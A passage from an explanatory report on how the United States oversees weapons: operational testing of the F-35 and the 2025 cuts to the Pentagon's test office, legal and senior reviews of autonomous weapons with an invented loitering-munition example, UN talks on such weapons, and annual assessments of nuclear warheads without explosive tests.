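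Fick had a point about what the approval would change, and this is a serious problem for the law. Congress required the director's report before a program could enter full-rate production, assuming that few units would exist by then. If the 64 trials had revealed a basic flaw, the services and their allies would already have owned hundreds of aircraft with it.

Public data also showed poor suitability. Over the year to September 2023, the average US F-35 was available to fly 51 percent of the time, against a goal of 65 percent. Only 30 percent of the fleet could perform all its missions, and none of the three versions met its requirements for ease of maintenance. The under secretary could still approve production, because by law the director only advises on that decision.

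The aircraft tested also differed from those being built. The February 2024 report assessed an earlier configuration, Block 3F. New F-35s had different computers, and their software worked so badly that the services refused delivery until July 2024. They then accepted aircraft for training, with some combat functions switched off. DOT&E estimated that dedicated operational tests of the new configuration would not begin until mid to late fiscal 2026, about two years after deliveries started.

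A simulator has the same problem when its aircraft changes. DOT&E's *Director's Introduction* says the validation set a baseline that engineers must keep updating as the F-35 gains new capabilities. Engineers can start from the evidence that the old model matched the old aircraft, but they have to check the parts that changed.

DOT&E can refuse to approve a test. In February 2023, it approved only four weapon events from the plan for one F-35 software version, because the aircraft and instruments for the rest weren't ready. But refusing to approve a test doesn't keep software off the aircraft. The year before, DOT&E had complained that the program kept sending insufficiently tested software to combat units.

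DOT&E also has limited power to enforce its direct orders. It told the F-35 test team to keep measuring the aircraft's visibility to radar in flight, using two test aircraft of each version. By DOT&E's fiscal 2024 report, the team had made no further measurements. DOT&E called this a violation of both the approved test plan and its own direction, but its main remedy was to publish that finding.

### Weapons that learn

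The office's manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, DoDM 5000.101, dates from December 2024. The statute on operational testing has no separate standard for such weapons, so a major program with a learned component needs the same approved plan and the same report as any other.

Some of the office's ordinary demands are hard to meet for software that learns. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E commonly required broader coverage of the environment and the enemy, better validation of simulations, and use of the latest software before it would approve plans. Each time engineers retrain the classifier in the hypothetical drone that picks its own targets, the program needs a reason to think that earlier trials still apply.

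Simulation looks attractive here because a computer can render a million snow-covered trucks for less than one winter exercise costs. To validate it the way the F-35 team did, the program would film real trucks from a drone, recreate the scenes in the simulator and compare the classifier's mistakes on the two sets of images. The mistakes themselves have to match, not just the error rates. A classifier that misses muddy trucks in real footage and shaded trucks in the simulator could score 95 percent on both, and the simulator would still predict poorly what the drone will attack.

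### The cuts of 2025

On May 27, 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by statute, and to cut its civilian staff. His memo also ended the office's contractor support. A year later, Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), published its review, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The review's team-by-team figures add up to 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026.

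The lawmakers' letter of August 2026 gives the starting number as 126, also citing GAO, but the table supports 89. The cyber team recovered most of its positions, going from 10 to 5 and back to 9, but the land warfare team went from 19 to 4 and had only 5 in January.

The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, a reduction GAO attributes to several factors. Each person still had more work. The number of programs per authorized civilian position rose from about three to nearly six in June 2025, then fell to just under four in January 2026, counting 173 programs on both dates.

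Staff who assess individual programs told GAO they had received more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They said this raised the risk that troops would get weapons with undocumented shortfalls. Stopping a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the loss of secure workspace made classified programs harder to oversee. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

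Much of this evidence comes from employees who had just lost most of their colleagues, so they had reason to describe the effects as serious. But the staffing figures support their account, and so does the nature of the work. Judging whether 65 defects in a simulator will distort an air battle takes someone who knows both simulators and air combat, so a land warfare specialist can't easily fill in.

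The staff also worried that the services could use a faster purchasing route, the middle tier of acquisition, to avoid some operational testing. Citing GAO, the lawmakers said only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts were on the office's oversight list in February 2026.

### Was the work redundant?

The Pentagon argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere, and Hegseth's memo projected savings of more than $300 million a year. The services do have their own operational test commands, and their safety boards look for hazards separately. One can argue that safety will suffer little because the same tests and safety reviews will continue, though fewer people in Washington will watch them.

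That argument is stronger for safety than for effectiveness. If a bomb's fuze can arm too early, the Navy's fuze panel should catch the flaw whether or not the director's office has a munitions expert. No safety board checks whether an F-35 can get past modern air defenses. The service test commands do, but Congress created the director's office because it didn't want to depend on the services' judgment alone. The lawmakers also asked Hegseth how he was accounting for the services' cuts to their own testing, since those cuts would weaken the backup he was relying on.

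A former Trump administration official doubted that "a couple of handfuls of people" could do even the work the law requires of the office. The lawmakers quoted that warning and complained that the department had given Congress no analysis to justify the cuts. According to the memo, the cuts would remove only redundant or optional work, so the obvious evidence to provide was a list showing who else does each task.

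Congress responded in December 2025 with provisions in the annual defense act that now appear in the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* section. The Secretary must request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. Until the end of September 2027, the Secretary also may not close, move or weaken seven test programs, including the cyber assessment and aircraft survivability programs. The Secretary can waive that protection for a program by sending Congress a plan and waiting 30 days.

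In their August 2026 letter, the lawmakers wrote that the department was not meeting the new requirements and urged Hegseth to reverse the cuts. GAO had reported in June that the office was still analyzing its workload and staffing needs. The lawmakers also objected that, by July 31, all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. The public had learned from those reports about the simulator's 65 deficiencies and the radar measurements that nobody made.

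## Lawyers and senior officials who clear autonomous weapons

A weapon can satisfy its safety board, pass its operational test and still be illegal to use. For example, a 1995 treaty protocol bans lasers built to blind enemy soldiers. States conduct legal reviews to check that their forces can use a new weapon lawfully. Autonomous weapons, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. For some of these weapons, the United States also requires three senior Pentagon officials to give their approval before development and again before troops receive the weapon.

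### The duty to review a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to review any new weapon they study, develop, acquire or adopt. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit using the weapon "in some or all circumstances".

Few weapons are illegal in all circumstances. A large bomb may be lawful against a bunker in empty country and unlawful against a single sniper in a full apartment building. According to the Red Cross's commentary on the protocol, a reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use and doesn't have to foresee every possible misuse. This keeps the review manageable, but the outcome then depends on how the military says it plans to use the weapon.

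Article 36 doesn't specify who should conduct the review, how much testing the reviewer needs, or whether anyone outside the government may see the result.

The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. It reviews weapons under Department of Defense policy, which dates from 1974, three years before the protocol. American lawyers therefore do much the same job as their British and Australian counterparts, but under a rule that the department set for itself and could change.

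### Who does the reviewing

In the United Kingdom, lawyers from the army, navy and air force do the reviews while posted to a military doctrine center at Shrivenham. The Ministry of Defence described their work in a 2016 booklet. They advise at several points during a purchase, so they can object to an idea before the ministry has spent much on it. They also consider how the law may change, since a weapon can stay in service for decades.

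In Australia, lawyers in the Department of Defence carry out legal reviews of weapons, and in 2018 the country sent the United Nations a paper describing its procedure. Each US military service runs its own reviews. The Army's go to its Judge Advocate General, its top uniformed lawyer.

In all three countries, the lawyers work outside the weapons program but inside the defense establishment. The program describes the weapon and its intended use and supplies the test data. The lawyer checks whether the weapon would be lawful if that description is accurate.

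An official with enough authority can accept a safety risk over a safety board's objection, but nobody in the department has the authority to accept a violation of the law of war. A lawyer's refusal is therefore harder to override, in principle, than a safety board's. But the hard cases depend on facts such as how often a weapon hits the wrong thing, and the lawyer has to get those facts from engineers.

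### The questions and the evidence

Countries word their questions differently, but most reviews cover the ones below.

| Question | Evidence the reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| Does a treaty or customary rule ban this type of weapon? | The design, the way it injures or destroys, and what sets it off |
| Would it cause injuries that serve no military purpose? | Medical and ballistic data on the wounds, compared with those from existing weapons |
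| Can its users aim it at a particular military target? | Accuracy: miss distances, and how often it mistakes civilian objects for targets |
| Will it keep working as intended? | Reliability: rates of duds, lost links and failed self-destruct devices |
| Can its users limit its effects? | Foreseeable effects: blast radius, fragments, fire, and how long any hazard lasts |
| Would it severely damage the natural environment? | Toxicity, persistence and the area affected |
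| Do special rules restrict how forces may use it? | Planned missions, operating instructions and training |

The law sets no limit on how often an autonomous weapon may make an error such as mistaking a bus for a tank. The lawyer has to decide whether the error rate is low enough for the weapon's users to distinguish civilians from military targets, as the law requires. The Navy's fuze panel, by contrast, can compare a fragment hazard with its limit of 1 in 10,000.

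### Why learned software strains the review

For an ordinary bomb, a lawyer confirms months or years before an attack that the bomb goes where its users aim it. The commander decides before each attack whether the target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. If software selects the target, part of the commander's decision is made when engineers train the software. The lawyer must then judge how the weapon will behave in attacks that nobody has planned yet.

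The reviewer also depends heavily on the program's test data, because a lawyer can spot an unlawful procedure in an instruction manual but not in a classifier's learned weights. Test results are the only practical substitute, but an overall average doesn't show where the errors are. Software that is right 98 percent of the time might be wrong about every ambulance if the test included few of them. A competent reviewer has to ask for the errors broken down by type of object and surroundings.

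Retraining may also make the review out of date. Suppose engineers add pictures of muddy missile launchers to the training data. The classifier then finds more launchers but also mistakes more fuel tankers for them. The weapon is now more dangerous to civilians, even though the airframe, warhead and manual haven't changed since the lawyer approved them.

The UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) has tried to write rules for changes to these weapons. Its *Rolling text* (December 2025 draft) called on states to review modifications with "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. It also called on states to prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning in real time.

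Somebody still has to decide which changes are significant. The program's staff know the software best, but a new review would delay their work. One workable approach is to run the same tests after every retraining and send the weapon back to the lawyer if any important error rate gets worse, though this catches only errors that the tests can reveal. The problem comes up often because developers keep updating AI systems. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, reported that observers raised concerns about these updates at a UN consultation in January 2026.

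### Clearing a loitering munition for some places only

Reviewers can approve a weapon for the circumstances that the evidence covers and prohibit its use in all others.

Take the hypothetical drone that hunts for enemy missile launchers, a type of weapon that soldiers call a loitering munition. The Navy's board worried that it would hit friendly troops, while the lawyer worries that it will hit a civilian fuel tanker. The program supplies these invented results:

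| Surroundings | Passes over civilian trucks | Mistaken for launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Open desert, daylight | 2,000 | 4 (0.2%) |
| Edge of a town, daylight | 200 | 12 (6%) |
| Snow | 0 | Unknown |

The drone also recognizes 92 percent of real launchers, both in the desert and near the town.

Suppose a stretch of desert contains three launchers, and about five civilian trucks will cross it during the drone's flight. On average, the drone would correctly identify 2.76 launchers (3 × 0.92) and mistake 0.01 trucks for launchers (5 × 0.002), so about 99.6 percent of the vehicles it labeled as launchers would be launchers. The chance that it would mislabel at least one civilian truck during the flight is about 1 percent. Because the error rate is based on only four errors in 2,000 passes, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.46 percent, which would raise that chance to 2.3 percent.

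The area near the town has one launcher and 200 civilian trucks. The drone would correctly identify 0.92 launchers on average and mislabel 12 trucks, so only about 7 percent of the vehicles it labeled as launchers would be launchers. The traffic alone makes the town much more dangerous than the desert. Even if better software lowered the error rate to the desert level, 200 trucks would produce 0.4 false launchers on average, and only 70 percent of the drone's launcher labels would be right.

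For snow, the lawyer has no data at all. The program could wait for a winter trial, or the lawyer could clear the drone now with conditions such as these:

- It may attack only the two launcher models used in the tests, and never people or other vehicles.
- It may search only open desert at least 10 kilometers from any town, where surveillance in the past six hours suggests that no more than five civilian trucks will pass.
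- It may search for 30 minutes at most, in daylight and without snow on the ground.
- It must disarm its warhead and crash in an empty area if it runs out of time or can't tell where it is.
- The approval covers only the software version that the program tested.

The December 2025 draft from the UN experts contained the same kinds of limits, on target types, duration, area and number of attacks. It also suggested confining such weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

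Conditions on a weapon's use replace a claim that is hard to support with one that is easier to test. The program has to show only that the drone stays away from towns, not that its classifier works near them. Engineers can fly the drone toward the boundary a hundred times, jam its satellite navigation and see whether it turns back or crashes where it should.

The traffic limit is weaker because it depends on people and on old information. If a convoy of 50 civilian trucks enters the desert an hour after the last surveillance flight, the chance of at least one mistake rises to about 10 percent, and the drone does not react. A condition on use deals with an untested circumstance only if a person or mechanism can recognize it in time to stop the attack.

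### The senior review in Directive 3000.09

The US rules on autonomous weapons are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The department first issued it in 2012. Its review by senior officials is in addition to the legal review and ordinary testing.

Before formal development, the weapon needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. All three officials must approve at each stage, so any one can block the weapon. Two of the four oversee how the department develops or buys weapons, though none of them builds the weapon. The 2023 reissue of the directive also created a working group on autonomous weapons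 (Emmons, 2023, *Defense Department Updates Autonomous Weapons Systems Directive*).

At the first approval, the officials mostly judge plans. The design has to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It must also reduce the chance and consequences of failures that could lead to an unintended attack. The program needs a preliminary legal review and a testing plan whose rigor matches the harm such an attack could do.

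Before the weapon is fielded, engineers must verify its hardware and software, and testers must try it in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts and uses practical countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt an operator for more input. The officials also check the training, operating procedures and protections against tampering, and the lawyers must complete a final review.

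The requirement to stop or ask is a sensible response to untested conditions, but it only helps when the weapon detects a problem. A drone can detect that it has left the permitted area by comparing its position with a map. But if it labels a fuel tanker as a launcher with high confidence, it detects no problem, so it does not stop or ask.

The directive's 2012 edition, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failures, along with jamming and decoys. After any change to the weapon, engineers must repeat earlier software tests to check whether the change has weakened a critical safety feature. A variant of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved.

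#### Exemptions and the waiver

Four groups of weapons don't need the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. If such a weapon is aboard an uncrewed vehicle and loses contact with its operator, it must not select new targets itself.
- Weapons that defend a crewed base, ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects such as incoming missiles.
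- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels against objects.
- Weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, such as a jammer that disables a drone's electronics.

The second exemption covers guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship, when the crew may have only seconds to react. The targets are objects, and the people a malfunction would harm are often aboard and watching.

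A homing missile that locks on after launch can still count as semi-autonomous if its users' procedures make it likely that the seeker will find only the target they chose. A loitering munition may therefore be exempt from the senior review if an operator picks one launcher and the munition starts searching only when it is close to that launcher. The same munition needs the review if it searches 50 square kilometers for any launcher. A program can change whether a weapon needs the review by rewriting the procedures for its use, without changing its code.

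The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, for an urgent military need. The lawyer may therefore have to rely on a weapon's testing without the three officials having judged whether it was good enough.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

As of March 2026, the directive had last been updated in January 2023, according to a primer from the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress. In a June 5, 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, the president ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline was September 3, and it isn't publicly clear whether the department met it. A 2023 law requires the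 department to notify Congress's defense committees of changes to the directive within 30 days, so lawmakers may know more than the public.

The two think pieces differ on how much to change. CSIS wants the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon to cover the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Just Security favors tightening the existing definitions. The difference matters if an AI system recommends a target, an operator approves it within seconds and an ordinary missile strikes it. The missile counts as semi-autonomous, so it needs no senior review, even though software did most of the selecting.

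Such arrangements may become more common. Bloomberg reported in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, carried by NDTV, that the military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to describe a possible future in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both accounts could be right, since the official was describing current practice.

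The department also called for faster legal reviews of counter-drone weapons. In a memo signed on September 28, 2026, Hegseth said lawyers should finish these reviews within 10 days of receiving the required information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Where testing suggests low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals while the remaining paperwork continues. The department reissued the memo in November as a "corrected copy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

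The 10 days start only once the lawyer has the information, so the limit is less drastic than it sounds. An interim approval can also be a sound response to uncertainty if it lists real limits and expires. But the memo makes refusing harder, because any rejection needs a signed explanation and goes to a Pentagon task force. Commanders must also weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Delay can kill people when enemy drones are attacking a base, but a reviewer with little data and ten days may still find it easier to approve a weapon than to explain a refusal.

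### Secret reviews by insiders

Critics of the legal review first object that few states seem to conduct it. More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, but surveys in the 2010s found formal review procedures in only about twenty states. Some other states may review weapons without announcing it. A state that buys weapons abroad may rely on the seller's assurances, although the seller reviewed the weapons for its own forces and plans.

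Governments also keep most results secret, because an enemy could learn from a table of the drone's mistakes how to disguise a launcher. At the UN talks, Turkey opposed any reading of the experts' text that would require states to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript. But when a state publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether its reviews are careful or just a formality. The US Army published its legal review of a combat shotgun in 1997, and a state could publish how many weapons it reviewed and how many it rejected or restricted without revealing any weapon's weaknesses.

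The reviewers' position inside the ministry is harder to defend than it was a few years ago. In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, whose offices are responsible for their services' weapons reviews. He said he didn't want lawyers to be roadblocks to the president's orders. No public evidence shows that any review changed as a result, but a lawyer would surely remember the removals when deciding whether to reject a favored weapon.

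Supporters reply that outsiders couldn't do the work. An insider has the clearance to see the classified test data and can ask for a trial near a town while there is still time to redesign the weapon. Supporters add that there is further protection after the legal review, because commanders and operators remain bound by the law of war each time they use the weapon. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the 2023 directive kept this duty.

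The point about access is a persuasive reason to keep insiders involved, but not a reason to stop others with a clearance, such as a legislature's own staff, from checking a sample of their work. The point about commanders is weaker for autonomous weapons than for others, because a commander can obey every condition the lawyer set and still send out a drone when nobody has properly measured its error rate near towns.

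### The 2026 weapons convention conference

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The December 2025 draft by the convention's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, included a paragraph on legal reviews. It said that states should determine whether international law would prohibit a weapon "in some or all circumstances", much as Article 36 requires, and encouraged them to exchange review practices voluntarily. A separate paragraph called for testing, including realistic simulations.

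Campaigners were unhappy with the word "should" in the draft's passage on weapons reviews. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that wants a treaty, told the experts in March that Article 36 already makes these reviews a legal obligation. It asked them to make that passage the basis for binding rules.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. Their chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said it contained measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But Human Rights Watch reported in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final version had dropped references to predictability,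 reliability, explainability and traceability, and to design and development. It blamed states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text. The deletions matter for weapons reviews because a reviewer has little basis for judging a weapon's effects without evidence that it is reliable and predictable.

The convention's review conference in Geneva ended early on November 21. It gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether to make it legally binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). A clear majority had at first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account by a treaty advocate. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the mandate says "elaborate" instead. The mandate also no longer refers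 to "prohibitions and restrictions".

Neither account reports a decision on legal weapons reviews. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. The expert group could return to the review provisions over the next two years, but it must work by consensus, so any member state can veto a decision. At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how humans should control these weapons.

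## Nuclear warheads assessed each year without explosive tests

The United States stopped underground nuclear testing in 1992, but officials still report every year on whether each type of nuclear warhead is safe, reliable and effective. Engineers who doubt that an old warhead will still explode with its intended force can't set one off to check, whereas a lawyer who doubts that a drone can recognize trucks in snow can ask for a winter trial.

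President Clinton ordered the annual reports in 1995, when he announced his support for a treaty banning all nuclear test explosions. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007), Clinton's condition for joining was that if the secretaries of energy and defense told the president a test was critical to confidence in a weapon, the president would be prepared to withdraw, in consultation with Congress. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, but the testing moratorium continued as national policy. Congress wrote the annual assessment into law in 2002.

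The laboratory directors certify a warhead once, when they establish that it meets its requirements in all the conditions it should encounter between storage and target. The certification lasts until it is withdrawn or the warhead is retired. The annual assessment is a check on whether the warhead still meets the standards it met when it was certified.

### Who writes the assessment and who checks it

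The U.S. Code's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress* requires four officials to write assessments: the heads of the three national security laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the part of the warhead that produces the nuclear explosion, and Sandia is responsible for most of the other components. The commander plans how the military would use the weapons and judges whether they can serve their military purpose.

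The laboratory responsible for a warhead writes the main argument that the warhead still works. GAO examined the 2005 and 2006 assessments and found that each took about 14 months. Dozens of scientists and engineers at each laboratory produced three to five drafts of a technical report on each warhead type. The other laboratories commented on the drafts, as did the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that oversees them all. NNSA also told the laboratories not to use the reports to promote particular upgrades or facilities. A laboratory that finds a problem may get money to fix it, so it might exaggerate problems as well as overlook them.

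Each director must also appoint a "red team", with experts from both other laboratories, to challenge the assessment. In the years GAO studied, red teams could interview employees without telling management first, and some members were retired, which officials thought made them more independent. The teams could question the warhead's engineers and advise the director, but they had no budgets of their own and could not run experiments or collect data.

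The law now also lets NNSA set up a stronger check, a "dual validation team" from the design laboratory that does not have lead responsibility for the warhead. The team gets all the surveillance and underground test data, does its own calculations and pursues its own experiments. If Livermore's scientists check a Los Alamos warhead this way, they don't have to rely on Los Alamos's computer model. Unlike the mandatory red teams, dual validation teams are optional.

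Strategic Command's commander relies largely on an advisory group outside the laboratories. Many of its members had worked at the laboratories, and the others were generally military retirees or people who had held positions with major defense contractors. Every June the group spent about a week questioning the organizations involved, then told the commander how confident it was in each warhead and where it disagreed with the laboratories.

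### How disagreements reach the President

The four officials must submit their reports by December 1. The secretaries of energy and defense can add comments and conclusions, but they must send the reports unchanged to the President by February 1. The President must forward everything to Congress by March 15. If the President misses that deadline, the four officials must brief the congressional defense committees by March 30.

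Each official must state whether any underground nuclear test is necessary. An official who answers yes must specify the test and explain why nothing else would resolve the problem. In their reports, the officials must also list tests that would be useful but not necessary, and state how ready the country is to conduct them.

No one in this process can veto a warhead the way a senior Pentagon official can block an autonomous weapon, but a secretary can't suppress an objection either. The summary sent to the President in March 2006 recorded that the Los Alamos and Livermore directors disagreed about whether their scientific tools were adequate, and that the laboratory directors and Strategic Command's commander disagreed about the long-term need for tests. The public can't follow such disagreements because the reports are secret.

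Officials told GAO that they would notify the two secretaries, the President and Congress of an urgent problem immediately, without waiting for the annual report. Before recommending an explosive test, they would consider replacing components, refurbishing the warhead, retiring some of the weapons, or approving an exception to a requirement.

Approving an exception means accepting risk, since the warhead stays in service without meeting a requirement. In 2023 GAO reported 60 exceptions and 30 limitations on US nuclear weapons. Half of the exceptions concerned safety. NNSA and Defense Department officials said none was serious enough to require removing a weapon from the stockpile.

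### Evidence in place of an explosion

Technicians randomly select weapons from the active stockpile each year, take them apart and inspect them. They also test them in laboratories or fly mock weapons in realistic conditions. If they find a significant problem, the laboratories investigate its cause, how many weapons have it and how it affects safety and performance. For the non-nuclear components, Sandia has enough test data to estimate failure rates statistically. Estimating them for the nuclear components is harder because nobody can explode a sample of warheads and count the failures.

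The laboratories rely on records of past underground tests, measurements of materials, and subcritical experiments, which compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. NNSA conducts the subcritical experiments about 1,000 feet underground and, according to HSToday, is building an instrument called Scorpius to take a series of X-ray images of the plutonium during them.

Scientists then simulate the whole explosion and compare the results with data from the old tests. The Pentagon's testers validated their F-35 simulator in much the same way, but they could fly more aircraft to get more data. Warhead scientists can add new measurements of materials and components, but the last full test explosion was in 1992. A plutonium core made in 1989, when the main US factory for them closed, was three years old at the time of that test and is now 37.

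### The ratio of margin to uncertainty

In 2001 the laboratories began developing a common method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. They use it to divide the explosion into critical steps and assess whether the warhead will get through each one with a margin.

One such step is the handover between the two stages of a modern warhead. The first stage, called the primary, must release enough energy to set off the second. The margin, M, is the primary's lowest expected energy minus the minimum that the second stage needs. The uncertainty, U, is how far the primary's energy could fall below its estimate plus how far the true minimum could be above its estimate.

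These invented numbers, in arbitrary units of energy, show how the ratio M/U works:

| | Warhead A | Warhead B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated energy from the primary | 60 | 50 |
| Estimated minimum needed | 40 | 40 |
| Margin (M) | 20 | 10 |
| Possible shortfall in the primary's energy | 5 | 7 |
| Possible increase in the minimum | 3 | 5 |
| Uncertainty (U) | 8 | 12 |
| M/U | 2.5 | 0.83 |

If both estimates for each warhead are wrong by their full margin of error, warhead A's primary still delivers 55 units, more than the 43 its second stage needs. Warhead B's primary delivers 43, less than the 45 its second stage needs, so warhead B could fail.

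Warhead B's ratio of 0.83 means that the laboratory can't rule out failure with the evidence it has, even though the best estimate is still 10 units above the minimum. The laboratory therefore needs to act. Better measurements might cut the uncertainty from 12 to 4, which would raise the ratio to 2.5 without any change to the warhead. Engineers could also increase the margin, for example by more frequently replacing the bottle of gas that boosts the primary.

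### What the National Academies found

Congress asked for an outside evaluation of the method. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, a chapter of the resulting 2009 report, called the method sound and valuable but found serious weaknesses in how the laboratories estimated uncertainty. The laboratories said that a ratio of margin to uncertainty just above 1 was not enough, because the uncertainty is only an estimate.

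The laboratories hadn't agreed on what U meant. Some uncertainties covered one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, and others covered two. Suppose the two errors for warhead B are independent and follow a bell curve. The ratio is 0.83 whether the 7 and the 5 are each one standard deviation or two, but the chance that the primary falls short is about 12 percent in the first case and about 1 percent in the second.

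The National Academies also found that the laboratories had concentrated on varying their simulations' inputs and seeing how much the results changed. This method misses errors in the simulations themselves. Some of the physics was crude or absent, and even the largest computers were not powerful enough to solve the best available models accurately.

Comparing simulations with experiments can reveal such errors, but the committee saw no clear way to estimate a simulation's accuracy for an experiment that nobody has done. The ratio therefore depends on someone's judgment of whether an aged warhead is similar enough to the ones that scientists exploded before 1992.

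The committee also separated two kinds of doubt that can both be reported as "90 percent", so an official who hears only that number can't tell which one applies. In the first, 90 percent of the warheads of a type work and the rest are duds because of differences in manufacturing. If two are aimed at the same target, the chance that at least one works is 99 percent. In the second, the warheads are identical, and scientists are 90 percent sure that they all work. Adding another warhead doesn't raise the chance of success, because it would have the same flaw as the first.

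In 2009 the laboratories still made limited use of the method in the annual assessment. The National Research Council, the Academies' research arm, urged them to report margins and uncertainties for every step they considered critical, and to write down how they produced the numbers. It thought they could in principle certify a new warhead without a test if the design was close enough to ones they had already tested, but they still needed a way to measure how close a design was.

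### How fast plutonium ages

The core of the primary is a piece of plutonium called a pit. As the plutonium decays, its radiation damages the metal, which partly repairs itself. JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, has reviewed the laboratories' work on this problem several times.

In 2006 JASON concluded that most types of primary had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years. In 2019 its program manager wrote that there were no "impending issues for the stockpile" but urged the government to restart pit manufacturing as quickly as possible, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2020). That advice came from a short first phase. NNSA said the study Congress had requested was too broad for JASON to finish in one summer.

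JASON's fuller study, *Plutonium Aging* (March 2026), found that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes so far do not call the weapons' present performance into question. It also noted that scientists had begun to observe some effects of aging after 2010. Those observations undermine any argument that the properties that matter don't change at all, but not the claim that the warheads work today.

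Predicting when they will stop being good enough is harder. JASON defines a pit's lifetime as the time until aging causes an unacceptable loss of margin. If warhead A lost 0.1 units of margin a year while its uncertainty stayed at 8, its ratio of margin to uncertainty would fall to 1 after 120 years. At 0.3 units a year, that would take 40 years. A difference too small to notice in a few years of measurements could therefore determine whether the country needs new pits within a generation.

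JASON warned in particular that statistical analyses of old data not collected to study aging are "difficult, and risky", and wanted rigorous external peer review before officials relied on them. It expected updated assessments for each weapon by fiscal 2030 if the research gets enough support, despite delays in building the equipment for better subcritical experiments.

JASON's scientists are outside the laboratories but depend on them for information. For the final phase of the 2006 review, JASON worked from briefings in which laboratory scientists described their own procedures and most of their lifetime estimates. Other outsiders have less information. *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* (Liang, 2026) reported that NNSA published the 2026 study's executive summary in August and withheld the full report. After an earlier JASON review, according to Physics Today's *JASON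 advisers say nuclear arsenal is good to go for decades*, NNSA complained that some findings read differently without the classified report, a claim that may well be true but that nobody without a clearance can check.

### The dispute over resuming tests

In October 2025 President Trump ordered the "Department of War", his administration's name for the Department of Defense, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Some people thought he wanted nuclear explosions, while others thought he meant missile flights. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that it is the Department of Energy that tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so constantly without nuclear explosions.

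In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said the United States would not return to huge explosions in the atmosphere, according to *US to Return to Nuclear Tests on Equal Basis, Without Atmospheric Explosions* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. In March his superior, Thomas DiNanno, told a Senate committee that the government had not decided what a test program would look like. He did not rule out full underground explosions.

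DiNanno accused Russia and China of secretly conducting underground nuclear tests and said this put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage", according to The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*. Both countries deny the accusation, and some experts have challenged it. In August, Yeaw said suspected Chinese tests justified preparing to resume explosive tests, according to Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*.

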